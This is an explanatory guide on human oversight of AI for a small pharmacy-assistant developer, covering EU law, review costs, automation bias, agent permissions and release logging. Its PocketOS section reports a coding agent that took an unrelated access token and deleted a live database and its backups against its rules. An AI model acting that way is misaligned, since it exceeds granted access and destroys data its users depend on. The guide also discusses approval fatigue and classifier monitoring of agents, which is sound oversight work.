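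For small sums of money, arithmetic can settle the question. Suppose a review takes two minutes of a clerk who costs £15 an hour, which is 50p, and 3% of proposed refunds are wrong. If the clerk catches all the wrong ones, a review saves 3% of the refund on average. It pays for itself when:

0.03 × refund > £0.50

Human review is therefore worthwhile for refunds above about £17, or above about £33 if the clerk catches only half of the wrong ones. A good way to estimate the 3% error rate is to have staff review every refund at first and record how many they reject.

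### Article 14 and the power to stop

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. The pharmacy assistant is probably not high-risk. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament's researchers updated this timeline in October 2026.

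Article 14 is useful to a small developer even outside its legal scope, because it lists what an overseer needs. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* puts it, the developer must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
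- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The article requires human approval of each output only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For those systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

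Designing the "safe state" takes more thought than adding the button. If a pharmacist stops the assistant at 9 p.m., some customers will be mid-conversation and some approved refunds may be on their way to the bank. The software should finish or cancel those refunds, tell customers that the chat has closed, and keep the emergency and out-of-hours numbers on the screen. The company should also test the button once a month.

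### Decisions that are only formally human

The AI Act places its duty on developers and deployers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

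An £8.40 refund is unlikely to count as similarly significant. Suspending a customer's account might, if the customer depends on the pharmacy for regular medicines. Pharmacies also face a stricter rule. Article 22 forbids automated decisions of this kind that use health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that order data for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even when the customer needs no prescription. An automated fraud check based on what people buy could therefore break the law.

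Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on each one. Human involvement has to be meaningful, and the person needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

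This matters a great deal to companies that sell software to other companies. If the company of eight gave each customer a fraud score and the pharmacies suspended nearly everyone who scored above 80, the company could be making the decisions, even though a pharmacy employee carried out each suspension. Rankings carry a similar risk. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters and shows them the reasons for each ranking. That should help if the recruiters also look further down the list. If a recruiter read only the top 20 of 500 applications, the ranking would in effect have rejected the other 480.

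The court did not say how often staff can agree with a recommendation before they are relying on it too heavily, but the company can record how often they depart from it. If staff have accepted 499 of 500 suggested suspensions, the suggestions may be very good, but the company will struggle to show that staff are making the decisions.

The rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 the member states' position on amending the EU's data protection rules. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the final text still had to be negotiated. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but whether a person was meaningfully involved still matters under British law.

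### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Requiring approval does little good if the system can act without it. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, learned this on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

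The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. The following morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

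Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In both accounts, the command is the same and Railway carried it out immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API had no such delay. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the delay to the API.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the option was not obvious when creating one. Both companies had reason to blame someone else, but on either account a token created for a minor task could delete everything.

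Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. Crane says Cursor's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards also had a gap, because it covered git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and did not mention storage volumes. Crane published the agent's "confession" too, but IMDA points out that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Crane's broader conclusion holds without it. He calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and wants the limits built into tokens and interfaces instead.

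### Permissions for agents

Separate credentials for the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, because a token that worked only there could not have given the agent access to the live data. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task needs, preferably for a limited time. It also advises never giving an agent more access than the person who authorised it has.

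The pharmacy assistant needs one credential that can read the logged-in customer's orders and another that can add a refund proposal to a queue. Neither credential should allow payments. A separate payment service can hold the bank credential and accept only proposals that a logged-in staff member has approved. Crane makes the related point that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, as it could if confirming only required typing DELETE into a box.

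The company's coding tools may be a larger danger than the assistant. The assistant has access to a few functions, but a coding agent on an employee's laptop can read any file there, including one with the password for the live database. Employees should keep such passwords off their laptops.

Permission tiers determine which actions need approval. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, can read files without asking. It needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. Permission for a type of system command lasts for the whole project, which saves users from repeated approvals but lets the agent do more and more without asking. Tencent therefore requires fresh approval if a command looks suspicious, even when it resembles one the user has already allowed. A small company could also delete all standing permissions every month and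 see which ones people still need.

Spending limits cap the loss when other safeguards fail. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and special hardware blocks anything above it. The company of eight can enforce a similar limit with ordinary software on its payment server.

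An automatic refund system will need several limits, because customers will soon find out about a single one. If the pharmacy pays refunds under £17 without review, someone will ask for £16.99 every week. A limit of two automatic refunds per customer per year would prevent this, and a limit of £300 a day for each pharmacy would cap the losses from a fault that affects everyone. A person reviews any proposed refund above either limit.

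A dry run shows what an action would change without carrying it out. Suppose a courier strike delays hundreds of parcels and the pharmacy asks the assistant to refund them all. Instead of sending 412 approval requests, the software could produce one summary: 412 refunds, £3,461 in total, six of them above £50, and three for customers who have already had their money back. A manager would spot the three duplicates much more easily in this summary than in a long queue of requests. Railway has a similar feature, called staged changes, that shows customers a list of the differences before any take effect. The approval should cover only the exact list the manager saw, so a refund added later needs its own approval.

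IMDA recommends fixed limits of this kind over instructions in the prompt wherever possible. But they can only stop actions that someone can define in advance. Restricting a system's credentials can't separate fair refusals from unfair ones, so the company still needs people to judge individual cases.

### What the reviewer sees and who decides

IMDA advises that approval requests be short and clear, state the risk, and leave out long logs and raw data. For a refund, the reviewer needs the customer's own words, the item and its price, the delivery date, any earlier refunds, the relevant line of the returns policy, and a plain explanation of what will happen if they approve it. For a flagged reply, the reviewer should see the full text.

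Reviewers often need more options than approve and reject. A pharmacist may want to correct one sentence of a reply instead of rejecting it, and a clerk reviewing a refund may want to ask for a photograph of the torn box. IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. That would be tedious for refunds but sensible for account suspensions, because the customer may later demand an explanation.

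The *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* from ISED, Canada's industry department, recommends writing down who has the authority to decide, how fast they should respond, and when to switch a system off. That authority has to include the power to say no, because a clerk who can approve a refund alone but needs a manager's permission to reject one will approve most of them. The company of eight employs no pharmacists, so it should have no authority over medicine questions.

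| Queue | Who decides | Target | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible self-harm | Pharmacist on duty | 5 minutes | Alert a second named person; the customer already has the crisis line number |
| Medicine questions | Pharmacist | 30 minutes during opening hours | Send no answer, give the out-of-hours number and keep the question open |
| Refunds | Clerk, or a manager above £100 | One working day | Pay nothing, alert the manager and tell the customer the new date |
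| Account suspensions | Pharmacy manager | One working day | Leave the account open and switch off automatic refunds for it |

The targets are invented, and each pharmacy would have to agree to its own. The last column matters most, because approvers will sometimes be unavailable. IMDA's rule is to deny an action by default when the people who approve it are unreachable. That works for payments and deletions. For a suspension, though, "deny" could mean either rejecting the suspension or blocking the customer, and blocking a customer's medicines because a manager is unavailable would be more harmful. The company should decide separately for each queue what happens when time runs out, and test this by leaving a dummy request unanswered.

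### How many people the queue needs

The filter with 4% precision flags 209 replies a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about seven hours. The pharmacies' customers also write at weekends, so that makes 49 hours a week. Allowing for holidays and sickness, the company would need about one and a half full-time reviewers, nearly a fifth of its staff. This doesn't include the medicine questions that the assistant passes to pharmacists.

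Seven hours of work also won't arrive evenly spread over a day. Suppose half of the flags come between 6 and 10 p.m., when people are home from work. That is about 26 an hour, and one reviewer can handle 30. It sounds like enough, but flags arrive in clumps and some cases take much longer than two minutes. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts, where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ is the number that one reviewer can handle:

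wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

With λ = 26 and μ = 30, the average wait is 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes. A second reviewer during those four hours would cut it to under half a minute. If reviews took three minutes instead of two, a single reviewer could handle only 20 an hour. The queue would grow by six an hour, and about 24 customers would still be waiting at 10 p.m. The formula assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary widely, so the real waits will differ. But waits typically rise steeply when a queue is near full capacity.

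The company could instead send each flag to the pharmacy it concerns. With 40 client pharmacies, each would get about five flags a day, or ten minutes' work. Their pharmacists have the right qualifications and may know the customer. But nobody will watch a screen for five flags a day, so replies would be slower unless an alert reached someone's phone. It would be reasonable to send medicine questions and possible self-harm cases to the pharmacy with an alert, and to let less urgent cases collect until a clerk has 15 minutes free.

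Some flags don't need individual review. When the filter replaces a reply about tablets with the fixed answer and passes the question to a pharmacist, nobody else has to decide whether the filter was right. Someone can check a sample of those cases at the end of the week. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.2% would help even more, because it would shrink the queue to about 29 cases, or one hour's work. This estimate doesn't cover how many of the harmful replies in either queue a reviewer would recognise.

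A pharmacy that still can't staff its queue should reduce the service it offers. The company can decide in advance that once the oldest medicine question has waited an hour, the assistant will stop taking new ones and show the pharmacy's phone number instead.

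## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

Suppose the pharmacy assistant drafts 1,000 replies, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer reads every one before it goes out. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong drafts, which leaves 40. But the reviewer also makes 5% of the 900 correct drafts wrong, which adds 45. Customers therefore receive 85 wrong replies instead of 100.

If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils, then:

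errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review lowers the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. With this reviewer, review helps only if the assistant gets more than 7.7% of its drafts wrong. If it gets 3% wrong, as in the refund example, review raises the number of errors from 30 to about 60.

As with filters, though, some errors matter far more than others. Suppose a dose filter with 4% precision flags 1,000 replies, so 40 are harmful. The same reviewer stops 24 of those and also blocks 48 harmless ones. This produces more errors than sending all 1,000 replies would, but it spares 24 customers a dangerous answer, and the 48 whose harmless replies were blocked only have to wait for a pharmacist.

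Reviewers both miss errors and reject correct work. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. Without AI, they missed 18.8% of the wrongly filled bottles and rejected 5.4% of the correct ones. With an AI that didn't display its uncertainty, they rejected 18.8% of the correct bottles that it flagged as wrong.

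In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved their own estimate across a clinical threshold to the AI's side. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right ones wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

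### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with AI systems older than today's language models. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured by Hedges' g), but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

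In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all different from those in the first analysis. The pattern was the same. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could change.

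For a company deciding whether to add a reviewer, comparing the combination with the AI alone matters more than comparing it with people alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 results by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI achieved alone (g = −0.54). The paper also cites an experiment in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

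A pharmacist who knows what else a customer takes should therefore improve on the assistant's answers about medicines, but a clerk who sees the same order record and returns policy as the assistant might not improve its refund decisions. In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results, but it is a reason to have the pharmacist answer medicine questions directly instead of approving the assistant's drafts.

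### Automation bias among doctors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not point out. For example, a clerk might approve a refund that the assistant recommended but the policy forbids, or might not notice that the assistant ignored half of the customer's message.

The experiment closest to the pharmacy's situation is Biro and colleagues' 2025 study. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Although 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, Medical Economics reports that all but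 one sent at least one reply containing an error.

If 13 to 15 doctors in 20 miss an error, the catch rate is 25% to 35%. A reviewer who caught 30% of errors but introduced errors into 5% of correct drafts would raise the number of errors in the opening example from 100 to 115.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

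Experience only partly helps reviewers catch a system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%.

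People also correct fewer errors when each correction takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment that found this among 2,784 people checking an AI's annotations. Rejecting a refund should therefore take no more clicks than approving one.

Some evidence points against a large effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing something close to their real job found a much weaker effect or none. But the doctors who reviewed replies to patients were experts doing a familiar job, so a small company should measure how many errors its reviewers catch rather than assume that hiring qualified people will be enough.

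### Approval fatigue in coding tools

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving too many requests. Coding agents provide the best data on it because they ask users for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Many had stopped reviewing them altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

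Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers to see what people would catch. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and they might well have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

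Poorly written approval requests make it harder for users to catch mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

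### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 government policies, but most of his argument also applies to a company that promises its customers human review.

He starts from the claim that people can't do what the policies expect. The experiments with doctors and coding agents support him, but they also show that results depend on the task. The pharmacists in the trial by Lester and colleagues caught 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles without help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to this pessimism by listing four conditions under which oversight can work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. At the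 pharmacy, this would mean the clerk can stop a refund, can see the order and the policy, is alert enough to concentrate, and wants to get the decision right. A clerk with a target of 60 cases an hour fails at least the last two conditions.

Green then argues that ineffective review still makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. This argument applies less to a refund assistant, which a company would probably launch even without review, than to a feature that lets the assistant draft dosage advice. No sensible pharmacy would launch that feature without the promise that a pharmacist checks every draft.

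He also argues that human review can shift blame from the developer to the reviewer. If a pharmacist approves 200 drafts in an evening and one harms a customer, the developer can say that a qualified person approved it. The pharmacist is then blamed for an error that the software produced and the workload made hard to catch. British consumer law limits this defence by making the business answer for its AI agent, but it doesn't settle how two companies divide the blame. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say the European Union divides responsibility for automation bias asymmetrically between developers and deployers. The company of eight could state in its contracts that a pharmacist's approval doesn't transfer responsibility for faults in the draft.

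Green concludes from this that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Public review would be excessive for a refund assistant, but the demand for evidence is reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also counts oversight as effective only if it "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the usual checklists can't easily establish this. The coding testers, for example, would have met a checklist requirement for human review even though they missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

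### Do the usual remedies work?

One common proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. Doctors diagnosed more accurately when advice came after their own first judgment, while veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it from the start. Radiologists who had already made a judgment rarely changed it, whether the advice was good or bad.

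In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, the AI intervened only when it disagreed with the pharmacist. Pharmacists lost more trust in it after a mistaken objection than when the same kind of mistake was on the screen from the start. The study measured trust and didn't show which method produced better decisions. The pharmacy's account suspensions are rare and serious, so it is probably worth the extra time to have a clerk read the evidence and record a decision before seeing the assistant's suggestion.

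Showing reviewers the AI's reasons has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis without reasons.

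However, the radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with faulty step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as when it came with the brief, faulty explanation in the standard output (30.6%). GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning. In cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older study in which clinicians given biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

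*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. The policy line and delivery date on the refund screen qualify, because a clerk can check them in seconds. A persuasive paragraph about why the customer deserves a refund would be harder to check and could make a bad proposal look better.

The evidence for showing reviewers the AI's uncertainty is a little more encouraging, but inconclusive. In the trial by Lester and colleagues, some pharmacists saw a chart of the AI's predicted probabilities, while others saw only its verdict. Each pharmacist checked just two misfilled bottles that the AI had wrongly approved. Pharmacists who saw the chart rejected these bottles in 25 of 30 decisions (83.3%), against 23 of 30 (76.7%) for those who saw only the verdict, a difference too small to establish that the chart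 helped.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A small developer could copy the traffic light by having other models rate each proposal.

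A company can plant known errors to check whether its reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's experiment used planted commands only to measure attention, so it doesn't show that planting errors makes reviewers more careful. Reviewers who know that some cases are tests might look harder, or they might learn to spot the tests.

The drop from 17% to 5% over a session suggests that rotating reviewers could help. At two minutes a case, a clerk reaches 50 cases after an hour and 40 minutes, so that would be a natural time to hand over. But Anthropic did not test rotation, and testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even fresh testers missed five of every six dangerous commands, so rotation would not make up for a badly designed review.

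The best-supported remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may reject a plan because they want something different, so the figures don't measure attention alone, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier reviewed actions. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

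Sending fewer proposals to a reviewer can also leave fewer errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 refund proposals are wrong, and the software picks out 100 doubtful ones that include 20 of the 30. The reviewer from the opening example catches 12 of those 20 and wrongly overturns 4 of the other 80. The 8 missed errors, the 4 wrong reversals and the 10 wrong proposals that nobody reviewed add up to 22 errors. Reviewing all 1,000 would leave about 60, and reviewing none would leave 30.

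### Measuring review in a team of eight

The company can get most of the data from its own log. For each case, the software should record what the assistant proposed, when the reviewer opened the case, what the reviewer decided and when. The override rate is the share of proposals that the reviewer changed or rejected. Time per case is also easy to calculate, though the median is more useful than the average because cases left open during breaks inflate the average.

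To measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, the company needs to plant some. Each month, an employee who doesn't review refunds could write 20 false refund proposals based on mistakes in the log, with the names and amounts changed. The planted mistakes should range from obvious to subtle, and the software must discard each proposal whatever the reviewer decides, so that no refund is paid. The company should tell reviewers that it plants mistakes, and should keep them out of the self-harm queue, where a false alarm could delay help for a real customer.

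One month of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20, the rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. After three months at the same rate, with 36 caught out of 60, the interval narrows to about 47% to 72%. With eight employees, it makes sense to pool all reviewers' results and use them to test the review process, because a difference between two clerks given ten planted errors each would mostly be due to chance.

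The company also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct proposals. Each month, a second person can review 100 past cases, half approved and half rejected, without seeing the first decision. At two minutes each, this takes a little over three hours. The second person makes mistakes too, so the two reviewers should discuss the cases where they disagree. Since rejections are far rarer than approvals, the company has to weight each half by the actual number of approvals or rejections before it calculates any rate.

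Several figures can suggest rubber-stamping, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Figure | Possible sign of rubber-stamping | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Close to zero for weeks | The assistant is nearly always right |
| Median time per case | Shorter than it takes to read the case | Most cases are of a familiar kind and need only a glance at one line |
| Time on hard and easy cases | About the same | The software has labelled the wrong cases as hard |
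| Catch rate on planted errors | Low, or falling during a shift | The screen lacks the evidence, or the later errors were subtler |

The override rate is easy to misread. A rate of 2% could come from a perfect reviewer checking an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time, or from a careless reviewer who catches only a quarter of the mistakes of an assistant that is wrong 8% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands its users approved were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and shouldn't count as evidence that users trust the agent more.

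A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. But the system also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered, and those unused drafts aren't evidence of how well people reviewed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. If pharmacists rewrite most of the assistant's drafts, the company should stop giving them drafts.

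When the figures look bad, the company can give a few of the missed cases to a reviewer who has no time limit. If that reviewer also misses the errors, the screen probably lacks necessary information, such as the date of the returns policy. If the reviewer finds them easily, workload or attention is the more likely cause, and the company should reduce the number of cases before blaming anyone. It can then put each queue's measured catch rate and wrongful overturns into the formula separately. If review adds more errors than it removes in a refund queue, the company should stop requiring approval for every refund, so the clerk can spend that time on the doubtful cases.

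## How can changes to a model be traced, tested and undone?

The pharmacy assistant's answers can change even if the base model stays the same, because its behaviour depends on at least eight parts. An ordinary change to any of them can cause a fault.

| Part | A change that looks harmless | How to identify the exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The supplier's newer version replaces the old one | The supplier's dated version name |
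| Fine-tuned weights and training examples | An employee adds another month of support chats | Hashes of the weights and the data |
| System prompt | "Keep replies short" goes in, and the assistant stops giving the pharmacist's waiting time | Hash of the text |
| Retrieved documents | A pharmacy uploads a corrected returns policy | Hash of each file |
| Tools | An engineer rewords the description of the refund function | Hash of the code and descriptions |
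| Filter rules, models and thresholds | The threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3 to reduce false alarms | Hashes and the numbers themselves |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes replies sound less repetitive | The numbers themselves |
| Surrounding code | The software sends the model the last 10 messages instead of the last 20 | Version number of the code |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, so an employee can check whether two long documents are identical by comparing their hashes. Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's list of likely ones. Raising the best-known setting, temperature, makes the software pick less likely tokens more often.

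Order records change every minute, so they don't belong on this list. The log should contain the records used to produce each reply, or a reference to them.

### From a complaint to its cause

The release record covers everything in the table. The company can give it a new number whenever any part changes, even if the change is one document for one pharmacy. An invented example might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

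```
Release          47
Live from        17 Nov 2026, 10:00
Replaces         46
Changed          Returns policy for pharmacy 12

Base model       supplier-model-2026-08-14 (pinned)
Fine-tuning      none
Sampling         temperature 0.2, at most 400 tokens
System prompt    v31           hash 9c41e7d2
Documents        212 files     hash b07fa915
Tools            v12           hash 4e8810cc
Filter rules     v19           hash d35b62fa
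Filter model     20B, local    hash 71aa09be
Thresholds       medicines 0.20, insults 0.90
Other code       v88           hash 0f6d3c47

Fixed rules      300 of 300 tests passed
Regression set   190 of 200 cases passed (release 46: 190)
Approved by      Operations lead
Reason           Pharmacy 12 corrected its postage charge
Go back to       46
```

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends the "approved by" and "reason" lines. It asks for a written authorisation, with reasons, from the person accountable for the system, based on test results. It also recommends that the company define its acceptance criteria before testing.

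Each line in the log then contains the release number:

```
2026-11-19 18:42:07  release=47  pharmacy=12  conversation=88213
documents=returns-12:5d20c3e1  tools=lookup_order
filter=passed  outcome=refund_refused
```

On 1 December a customer complains that the assistant refused to refund an unopened box because the 14-day returns period was over. The pharmacy allows 30 days. An employee finds the conversation, sees that the assistant was running release 47, and compares that release's record with the record for release 46. Only one file differs. Whoever corrected the postage charge had edited last year's policy, which still had the 14-day limit.

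To confirm that the suspected file caused the refusal, the employee sends the customer's message ten times to each release, and only release 47 refuses. The employee then searches the log for the same file hash and finds 31 refusals since 17 November, so the pharmacy can write to all 31 customers, 30 of whom never complained. All the tests had passed because none of the 200 cases covered pharmacy 12's returns period, so the company adds one that does.

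If release 47 had also contained a new system prompt, the employee would have had to test the two changes separately. Small releases make faults easier to trace, and they take little effort when the tests run automatically.

### Logging and privacy

The log that makes this search possible also contains health data, because it links customers to medicines. A leak of two years of pharmacy conversations could easily do more harm than all the wrong refunds combined. EU and British data protection laws require a company to collect only the personal data it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary.

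The company can reduce the conflict by keeping two logs. The first could keep lines like the one shown above, which contains no message text or name, for two years, so the company can see how refusals changed from release to release. The second, which is encrypted, can store the messages and delete them after perhaps 90 days unless a complaint is open. The right period depends on how late complaints arrive. If nearly all arrive within two months, keeping messages for a year adds a lot of risk and helps the company explain very few extra faults.

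The short lines are still personal data as long as anyone can use the conversation number to find the customer. Replacing phone numbers with their hashes doesn't make them anonymous either, because someone could hash every possible phone number in a few minutes and look for matches.

An engineer rarely needs to know who the customer was to find a fault, so the company can restrict the text store to two employees and record each time they open a conversation. Before a real conversation becomes a test case, someone should change the name, order and medicine. The pharmacies also have a say, because the company normally holds this data for them, and the contract should state how long it keeps each log. The supplier of the base model may also keep copies for a time, so its retention terms matter too.

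### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

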